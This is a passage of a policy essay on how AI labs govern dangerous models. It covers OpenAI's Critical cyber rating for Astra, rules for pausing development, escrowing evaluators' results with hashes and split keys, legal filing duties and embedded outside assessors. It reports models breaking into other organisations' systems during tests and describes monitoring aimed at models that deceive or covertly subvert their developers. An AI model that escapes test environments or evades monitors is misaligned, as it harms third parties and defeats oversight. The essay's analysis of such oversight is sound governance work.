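Astra's rating had effects that the attack alone doesn't explain. Astra was not involved in the attack, yet OpenAI put it under the strictest security controls and, after the finding, extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI also read its own threshold cautiously. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts had tested Astra against one browser and one operating system, and the company could have argued that two systems are not "many".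 Astra broke into both, although the browser took 29 hours in a version that lacked some protections and another 12 in the official one. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

But OpenAI didn't fully follow its rule for a Critical model, which was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. It halted only part of the development. The company could answer that on 7 August it suspected that Astra was Critical but hadn't confirmed it. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had set stricter standards and judged that Astra met them. That answer holds up, but it shows a weakness in the rule. OpenAI can end a halt by setting new standards, because it also decides whether they are adequate.

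OpenAI had also meant to write the standard much earlier. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines and described the framework for codifying them as still unfinished. OpenAI had therefore committed to the threshold for Astra in advance, but it worked out the safeguards in a few weeks, when the model was already finished.

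OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept for the training pause, which by OpenAI's own dates began after the attack and before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra. The attack probably also affected how OpenAI read its rules. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the framework's wording gave both sides some support. It lists the disputed safeguard without conditions for large-scale internal use, but the neighbouring column links the danger to models that can also act alone for long periods. OpenAI took the narrow reading in February and a cautious one in August. A company under scrutiny has good reason to read its own rules strictly, but two cases can't prove that the attack made the difference, and the change may also reflect that a Critical rating is more alarming than a High one.

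OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against restricting Astra's best cybersecurity features. It treats sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026), so the restriction cost it some business. But calling a model too good at hacking to release immediately advertises it to cyber defence customers, and the staged launch let OpenAI sell the rest of the model to everyone else in the meantime.

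The threshold is most likely why Astra got special treatment and why the public heard about it. The attack made the treatment stricter, and OpenAI kept it short because it wanted to launch. A different company, or OpenAI in a less eventful month, might have done much less and still complied with the same wording.

Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's pause on some development of its Astra model, but John Strand, who owns a security firm, was more critical. He told Muncaster (*OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, 2026) that AI companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and "didn't do it themselves".

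One of the new rules is a better pre-commitment than the Critical threshold because it makes pausing the default when staff are in doubt, so nobody has to persuade anyone else to pause. If OpenAI's monitors detect that a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. In June, before this rule, staff received an alert and let the test continue.

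### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
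- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI burden honest customers and stop few attacks. Nick Mo, chief executive of another security company, made this point about Astra, telling Muncaster that freely downloadable models already had similar abilities.

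The clause's best feature is that it requires a public acknowledgement, which would let outsiders dispute OpenAI's reasoning. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is freely available, almost any single company can argue that its own model adds little to the danger. And a promise to stay more protective than a rival requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. If one developer's safeguards blocked 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 95%, OpenAI could drop to 11% and keep that promise. The only remaining limit would be the condition about added danger, which OpenAI judges itself.

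OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. An evaluator might therefore see the group accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model, while the public would hear only that the group had found them sufficient.

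OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its statements about Astra. It had little need to, because it was ahead of its own earlier models and under close watch. The clause will matter more when a rival has already launched and OpenAI's evaluators want another week for testing.

### Anthropic's changes to its own rules

Anthropic has changed one of its rules shortly before having to apply it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set security standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed one of these standards, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

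The narrower standard may have been the right one. An employee whose job requires access to the weights is very hard to stop, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model required it. It also listed the change in its public record of revisions. But given the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic relaxed the rule because it was unreasonable or because the company couldn't meet it by the launch. Anthropic would have avoided the suspicion if it had made the change six months earlier or applied it only to the next model.

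In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to hold back a model, and if necessary stop training it, when its safeguards fell short of the required standard. The new version relies instead on a public roadmap of planned safeguards and on regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

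A risk report has some advantages over a threshold. Anthropic has to set out its whole argument, which staff and outside reviewers can then attack, whereas a company that clears a numerical threshold can stop examining the risk. But missing a goal on its roadmap or writing an unconvincing report has no automatic consequence for Anthropic. An evaluator who believed that a model was too dangerous to release could once point to a promise, but now has to win an argument against people who want to launch it. The chief executive is one of the two people who judge that argument.

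The summer of 2026 allows a rough comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI, which still had a written commitment to halt, paused some of its work. Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Muncaster reports that three Claude models had hacked outside organisations from a test environment only weeks earlier, which makes that answer less reassuring. The written commitment may not explain why the companies responded differently, since the incidents differed and OpenAI also had a model it suspected of being Critical, but it did give people at OpenAI who favoured a pause a commitment they could cite.

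### Do labs need this much flexibility?

The labs' best argument for flexibility is that tests go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the flaws in training. A lab that committed to that test for three years would learn nothing from it. But a registered plan needs to last only from the end of one model's training to its release, usually a few weeks. Evaluators can write a new plan for each model, and if they find a fault partway through, they can publish the amendment and both sets of results.

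Labs also argue, correctly, that no score can replace judgement. An expert who reads a model's answers may see that some were lucky guesses, or that the test missed some of the model's knowledge. A plan leaves room for judgement if the evaluators record the conclusion it implies before explaining why they disagree. A plan for Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 would have fixed in advance whether to question respondents again. Anthropic could still have followed up, but it would have had to question all 16 or explain why it chose only the five with worrying answers.

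Competition from rivals is the strongest argument against a long unilateral pause, but it bears only on whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, not on whether the model crossed it. A lab could therefore commit firmly to its tests, elicitation and threshold, and still allow itself to go ahead through a signed and recorded override. According to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across labs and countries. With those tools, a lab could promise to pause if its rivals did too, and keep that promise without falling behind them.

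Modest consequences are also easier to carry out. "Halt further development" would stop most of a company's research for an unknown period, and when the time came, OpenAI halted only part of it. A registered extra week in the 52% case would disrupt a lab far less, so a chief executive would have a weaker excuse for breaking the rule. Labs could reserve the drastic consequences for the clearest cases and attach short, automatic delays to the doubtful ones, which will be far more common.

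Labs need to be able to correct bad rules, and the law has begun to regulate how they do it. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so the company can presumably drop those practices when it likes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish, within 30 days, the reasons for any material change to their safety framework. That helps the public but may be too late for an evaluator, since a lab could change a rule, launch a model under the new version and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

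A lab could close that gap itself by applying any relaxation only to models that haven't started testing. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard or launch with a public admission that it didn't.

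## Can results be lodged outside the lab before the release decision?

A lab that registers its test plan with a third party could lodge the results there too, before executives decide on the launch. Managers could still reject the finding, but they could not quietly rewrite it or drop it once its author left. Andreas Georgiou's Greek deficit figures stood despite his prosecution, partly because Eurostat already had them.

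In an escrow, a third party holds something and hands it over only under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow for software. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes how a developer deposits a program's source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt. The agent has little to decide beyond whether the agreed event has happened.

No AI lab is known to use a true escrow for its evaluators' results. OpenAI records its results in a report it writes itself, and its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention depositing them with anyone outside the company. A lab could have an undisclosed arrangement, but a secret escrow would do little to reassure the public.

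### Depositing the 52% result

Suppose the evaluators in the 52% case finish their report 14 days before the launch. They could deposit it in five steps:

1. They write down the score, the interval of 45% to 59%, the test settings and their request for another week, and attach the logs.
2. They add a long random number to this record and compute a fingerprint, or hash, of the two together.
3. They send the fingerprint to a time-stamping service outside the lab, which signs it with the date and time.
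4. They encrypt the record and the random number and send the encrypted file to a trustee.
5. They split the key to the file among three holders, any two of whom can open it together.

Only then would the report go to the safety committee and the executives.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a fingerprint, which has 64 characters if the evaluators use the common SHA-256 function. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing "52%" to "49%" in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the lab later produces what it calls the original report, anyone with the report and the random number can recompute the fingerprint and see whether it matches.

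The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. A test with 200 questions has only 201 possible scores, so without the random number, a rival who knew the layout of a short record could compute all 201 fingerprints and look for the match. A random number of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is far too many to try. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar step in a system for reporting sexual misconduct, where each user's email address is hashed together with a four-digit PIN. Such a PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a lab should use a much longer random number.

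| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The record has not changed since the evaluators computed it | Whether the test was any good |
| Time stamp | The record existed by that time | When the evaluators ran the test |
| Deposit | The trustee has a file that the lab cannot delete | Whether the file contains the right record, until someone opens it |
| Split key | No single holder can open the file or block its opening | Whether two holders might collude |

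If the evaluators had only two days for elicitation, the escrowed score would still be too low, and the deposit wouldn't get them the extra week they had requested. But if the system card later reported "no clear crossing", the lab would know that a dated record of the interval and the refused request existed somewhere it couldn't reach.

### How two of three holders can open a file

The usual way to split a key is Shamir secret sharing, which works because two points determine a line. Suppose the key is 7. The evaluators' software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, which is the value of y at x = 0. One holder alone can't find the key, because a line through a single point can cross the y-axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and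 arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the key, including its size.

Splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can open the file, protects against both loss and leaks. If a single holder had a 5% chance of losing the key, the file would have a 5% chance of staying shut forever. With three independent holders, at least two would have to lose their shares, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The same calculation applies to leaks. The lab should hold at most one share, since with two it could keep the file shut by withholding both.

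A court can still order a file decrypted. Rajan and colleagues point out that if any Callisto employee had a key, a subpoena could oblige Callisto to decrypt its users' records. Callisto therefore gives the keys to outside lawyers instead of its own staff. The lawyers receive the records as requests for legal advice, which they can generally keep confidential. This would be a poor solution for a lab, because it could also keep the results from a safety regulator. Splitting the key between two holders doesn't help much either, since a court can order both to cooperate.

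A lab should assume that anything in escrow may come out in a lawsuit. Thieves could also copy an encrypted file now and open it years later if someone finds a weakness in the encryption. The evaluators should deposit only the fingerprint of anything that would help a person make a weapon, such as the model's working instructions for growing a pathogen. The lab would keep the dangerous text on its own secure systems, and a cleared inspector could check it against the fingerprint.

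### Eleven files out of twelve

A fingerprint shows that a record is intact, but not that the lab deposited every record. The trustee needs the registered test plan to check that. If the plan lists 12 tests and only 11 files have arrived by the deadline, the trustee can see that one is missing without opening any files, and can ask the lab which test it was and what happened to it.

The missing test may have an innocent explanation. Software crashes, and evaluators sometimes find that a test is faulty, as OpenAI did with one of Astra's biology tests. In either case, the lab could deposit a short signed note explaining why there is no result, and the trustee would then have 12 files.

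A lab could run each of its 12 tests six times and deposit only the five lowest scores from each, and a count of tests would still show all 12 covered. The test software could prevent this by numbering every run and depositing each record automatically. If runs 1 to 72 took place and the trustee received 60 files, the trustee could see which 12 were missing. Someone could still hide a run by using a computer that the software didn't monitor. An auditor with access to the lab's computing records would have to find that run.

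A lab could also deposit a worthless file to reach the expected number, because the trustee can't tell an encrypted report from encrypted nonsense. Opening a random sample would deter this. If one file in 12 were worthless and the holders opened three at random after every launch, they would have a 25% chance of finding it. Over four launches with one worthless file each, the chance of finding at least one would be 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). As with rechecked tests, the sample should always include the results closest to a threshold.

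The lab could publish the number of deposits without revealing anything about the results. Ayres and Unkovic recommend something similar for escrows that hold employees' complaints, with the number of deposits at each large employer published on a regular schedule so that nobody could connect a new deposit with a recent event. An AI lab would probably want to wait until launch day, since rivals would infer from 12 new deposits that a model was nearly ready.

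### When should the holders open a file?

A lab and its trustee have to agree in advance on what will open a file. Four possible conditions carry quite different risks.

| Condition | Security | Trade secrets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Hazardous details come out unless someone has removed them | Small after two years, larger after two months | None, because every file opens |
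| A mismatch with the system card | Small if one cleared reviewer reads the file | Small with one reviewer | Many, from corrections and editing mistakes |
| An evaluator's dismissal | Large if the file goes to the public | Large, because a departing employee could time it | Many, from ordinary departures |
| A regulator's request | Depends on how well the regulator protects files | Depends on confidentiality law | Few, but the regulator has to know to ask |

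The simplest rule is to open every file on a fixed date, like a statistical agency's release calendar, because nobody has to decide when to open a file. Since every file is opened, opening one doesn't imply an accusation. But a date far enough away to protect the lab's secrets is too late to affect the launch. The eventual opening could still deter executives who expect to be at the company, or in the industry, two years later.

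A mismatch between the deposited record and the system card is closer to what evaluators fear, but someone has to notice it while the full record is still encrypted. The evaluators could also deposit a one-page summary that the trustee can read, with the main scores, their intervals and the evaluators' conclusion. On launch day the trustee would compare the summary with the published card.

Honest errors, such as those in the cards for Astra and Mythos 5.1, would cause many mismatches. If each card has 100 figures and each figure has a 1% chance of an innocent mismatch, 63% of cards will contain at least one. Comparing only the ten most important figures would cut this to about 10%. The trustee should also give the lab a few days to correct the card or explain the mismatch before anyone opens the full file.

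Dismissal is the riskiest trigger for releasing the file. It would discourage a lab from removing an evaluator to suppress a result, but a team of 100 that loses a tenth of its members each year would have ten departures to check, most of them unrelated to any finding. An evaluator with a grudge could also try to get fired in order to publish the file. Sending the file only to the directors' safety committee would remove most of the danger. The committee may be entitled to the results anyway, so a false alarm would mean only an hour of unnecessary reading.

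A request from a regulator is easier for a lab to accept, provided the regulator can keep the file confidential, but officials rarely know what to ask for. The missing-result check would help, because an official doesn't need a biology degree to ask where a missing result is.

### What escrows for misconduct have achieved

Most of the experience with escrowed information comes from reports of misconduct. Ayres and Unkovic proposed an "allegation escrow" for sexual harassment, in which a victim deposits a complaint with an escrow agent, who forwards it only if someone else names the same person. Victims who don't want to be the first to complain may be willing to deposit one, and investigators can put more trust in two accounts if neither person had heard the other's.

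Ayres and Unkovic simulated a complaint escrow for professors who harass up to four students each, with complaints released once two students name the same professor. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly without an escrow, that 5% of those would use the escrow instead, and that 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent would also use it. The escrow raised a harasser's chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. About 74% of complaints in escrow were never matched, and requiring three complaints instead of two raised that share to 97.1%. Professors who harassed only one student became slightly less likely to be investigated, because some victims who would have complained directly used the escrow instead, where their complaints could not be matched. The inputs were guesses, based partly on informal questions to professors and students, and the model left out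 false complaints.

Later results from a working escrow were less encouraging about matches. Callisto, a non-profit, gave students a website where they could record an assault, report it to their college, or have the college told only if another student named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students put 30.1% of their completed records into the matching escrow that year and sent 13.7% to their college. Of the records in escrow, 15% matched that year and 10% had matched since 2015. Callisto reports the same 15% match rate for the two-year pilot of its newer system. Survivors who visited the website were six times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, but people already thinking of reporting are more likely to visit it.

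An escrow for settling lawsuits did much worse. In 2001, Nebraska began letting each side deposit a confidential offer with an agent, who would reveal the offers only if they overlapped. Ayres and Unkovic report that litigants deposited 252 offers and settled one case, apparently because usually only one side made an offer. The state ended the programme in 2004.

An escrow for test results should not wait for a second person to deposit a matching record before releasing the first, because often only one team has run a given test. A set date, a comparison with the system card or a regulator's request could trigger the release without a colleague having to come forward.

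Matching might suit evaluators' doubts better than their results. If testers deposited doubts like those about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, managers would learn whether several people had independently noticed the same problem. But a small team may often fail to produce a match. Suppose six testers have a doubt and each has a 20% chance of depositing it. The chance that at least one does so is 74%, but it falls to 34% for at least two and 10% for at least three. A lab would do better to forward every doubt without the tester's name and say how many others had raised it.

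An escrow can also discourage people from speaking up. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, adding an escrow lowered the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%. An evaluator might likewise deposit an objection, feel that she had done her duty and stay quiet in the launch meeting. Decision-makers should receive the same report that she deposits, so that depositing it never replaces telling them.

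Several of Ayres and Unkovic's other design choices would work for a lab:

- Depositors could not withdraw a complaint for a year or two, but could have it released early. An evaluator who can't withdraw a report has an easy answer to a manager who asks her to.
- The person accused could deposit an account too. A manager who refused the extra week could record the reasons while they were fresh, instead of trying to remember them two years later.
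- The escrow service would be legally separate from the employer, which might otherwise press it for information.

They would also let the agent hold back complaints made in bad faith. A trustee for test results doesn't need that power, because a score isn't an accusation, and the lab could lobby a trustee who had discretion to withhold results.

The lab would have to authorise the deposits in advance. Otherwise an evaluator who sent a report to a trustee could be accused of mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI made that accusation against the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

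### What companies must file with governments

The nearest existing practice is filing reports with public authorities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send reports on their models to the EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable models.

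| Who receives it | What the company files | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery |
| A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Summaries of internal-use risk, as in California | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
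| The same New York office | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours of concluding, or reasonably believing, that one has occurred |
| EU AI Office | A Safety and Security Model Report | By the time the model goes on the European market, with later updates |

In both states, the company has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's system is already running. The emergency office's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where companies can file both kinds of report and the public can report incidents.

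These filings would do little for the evaluators in the 52% case. Under California's act, critical safety incidents cover death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, so a worrying test score is not one. The score might appear in a quarterly summary, but only if it bore on the lab's own use of the model, and the summary might not be due until long after launch.

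California also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The company can do this on launch day, so it doesn't have to give the results to anyone outside before deciding to release. Europe's model report is fuller, but the company still doesn't have to submit it before making that decision. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update this report for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which could happen often at a company with frequent launches.

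Management controls what goes into all of these documents. California's act places the duties on the company and doesn't require an evaluator to write, sign or see a filing. The New York and European rules are also directed at the company. A summary for California officials could therefore omit the same details as one for the chief executive, and officials who had never seen the original would have no reason to notice. Employees who report a danger themselves have some legal protection, but this route depends on someone choosing to come forward.

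The public will learn little from the filings either. California exempts them from its public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed, but the act requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

California prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own safety framework, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A violation would be hard to prove because the state would need to know what the company's evaluators had told it, which a dated report in escrow would show.

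A lab's lawyers may advise against escrow for the same reason. Ayres and Unkovic expected employers to resist harassment escrows because courts might hold the unreleased complaints against them. Evaluators might also write more cautiously if they expected a court to read what they wrote. But escrow would give an honest lab some protection, since the same file could prove that it had been honest in its system card.

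New York may have the best opportunity to try escrow. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which might allow it to ask for fingerprints along with the summaries. Spangler reported the first full-time hire at the department's new AI oversight office in September 2026, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. By November the office had opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general had set up an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office would struggle to check hundreds of pages of technical results, but even a very small staff can count fingerprints against a list of registered tests.

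California's act already provides part of an escrow. A company that removes material from a document it has to publish must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But the company keeps that version itself, so an investigator who asked for it years later would have to trust that nobody had edited it. If the company included a cryptographic fingerprint of the full version in the published document, the investigator could check that the full version hadn't changed since then. The fingerprint would add 64 characters to a system card and reveal none of the removed text, and a lab could start including one with its next model.

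## Do outside assessors inside the lab make its evaluators harder to ignore?

An embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside the lab with access to its systems or staff, could notice before the launch that the lab had softened a finding, while an escrowed file might prove it only two years later. In the 52% case, the assessor would read the evaluators' report, the committee's summary and the draft system card. If the summary left out the report's request for another week, the assessor could ask who had cut it, and managers who expect that question have a reason to leave the request in.

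Outside assessors can also help before they read anything, because gathering evidence for them can lead a lab to problems it had missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts to find the three break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material to share with METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

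Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a lab's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alerts. Apollo hoped to become an embedded assessor when it wrote this, but the alert that OpenAI staff received in June and decided not to act on supports its argument.

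### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October, and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

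| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| People | Six | Six from Apollo, plus staff from the other three |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and employees, depending on the assessment |
| Scope | Whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments; incidents; the alignment of its models and training | A separate subject for each assessor |
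| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI gave its four assessors different jobs. Apollo will examine whether models could subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's job looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

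Transluce has the assignment closest to the subject of internal evaluators, because it will judge how good their tests are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also gives an unusually full account of its terms:

- **Payment.** Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which provides the computing power, devices and desks.
- **Staff.** OpenAI has to approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
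- **More access.** Transluce can ask for it and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.
- **Disputes.** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the directors' Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly.
- **Publication.** Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full findings, without redactions.

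The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these terms. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations had missed deception in an internal model, it could not publish the finding. But the directors, who can halt a release, would still receive it directly rather than through a manager's summary.

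OpenAI's protocols also provide for a responsible disclosure period, which can delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company said in September that labs need time to fix a problem before others read about it. That makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored their evaluators, which nobody could use in an attack. The protocols also include cool-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an examiner and the company it examined, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for some auditors.

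### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Several safety researchers complained that OpenAI's terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact for two outside evaluators before the company dismissed him in October, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

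OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible but noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

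The critics are right about the pledge, because an assessor with a list of approved records sees only what someone thought to include, while an employee can read a colleague's message and ask about it. Still, OpenAI has a fair argument for starting small. It was letting outsiders near unreleased models a few months after a serious security failure, and six people who spend four months on one subject may understand it better than six people free to look at everything.

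The rules on talking to staff are harder to defend. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Suppose the evaluator who was refused a week in the 52% case isn't on the approved list. She can't tell Apollo about it without OpenAI hearing that she wants to talk, so she may well keep quiet. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but they would first have to know whom to ask for.

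Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule helps keep Apollo from publishing gossip or mistakes. But when managers refuse a request for more time, they often do it in a meeting or a corridor, where nobody writes it down. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can publicly report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know what the statement was.

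The right to explain such limits may be the most valuable part of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, so they would learn if a lab hid too much. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this disclosure "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

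### What METR's reviews of Anthropic have changed

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before either company had embedded assessors, and those reviews give some evidence of what outsiders achieve with less access. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or otherwise act on goals of their own. Anthropic judged the risk that they would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. Anthropic published METR's review alongside one by its own staff. This was an easy test of the reviewers' independence because they had no alarming conclusion to defend.

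The reviews became more critical in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviewers could read the unredacted report and thought it generally represented its evidence clearly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, they also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

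That spring's review of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees also had a practical effect. After pointing out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, METR (2026) published a second review alongside the first to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An internal evaluator might have spotted the same error, but would have had to persuade a manager to correct a document the company had already published.

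In October, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report, as a security blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The researchers thought "low" was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

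Anthropic should be more worried by this reasoning than reassured by the verdict, because if the models are safe because they are weak, there is less reason to think each more capable model is safe. An evaluator inside Anthropic who had argued that the safeguards were poor could now cite an outside review that supports her view, even though it accepted the company's overall rating.

Private evidence changed Jurkovic and colleagues' view on one important point. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic, and they could learn this only from someone who had read both versions and didn't work for Anthropic.

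The October review, however, is better read as a baseline for what outsiders can find without being on site than as a test of the new embedded arrangement. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new terms, and its researchers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but didn't use it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

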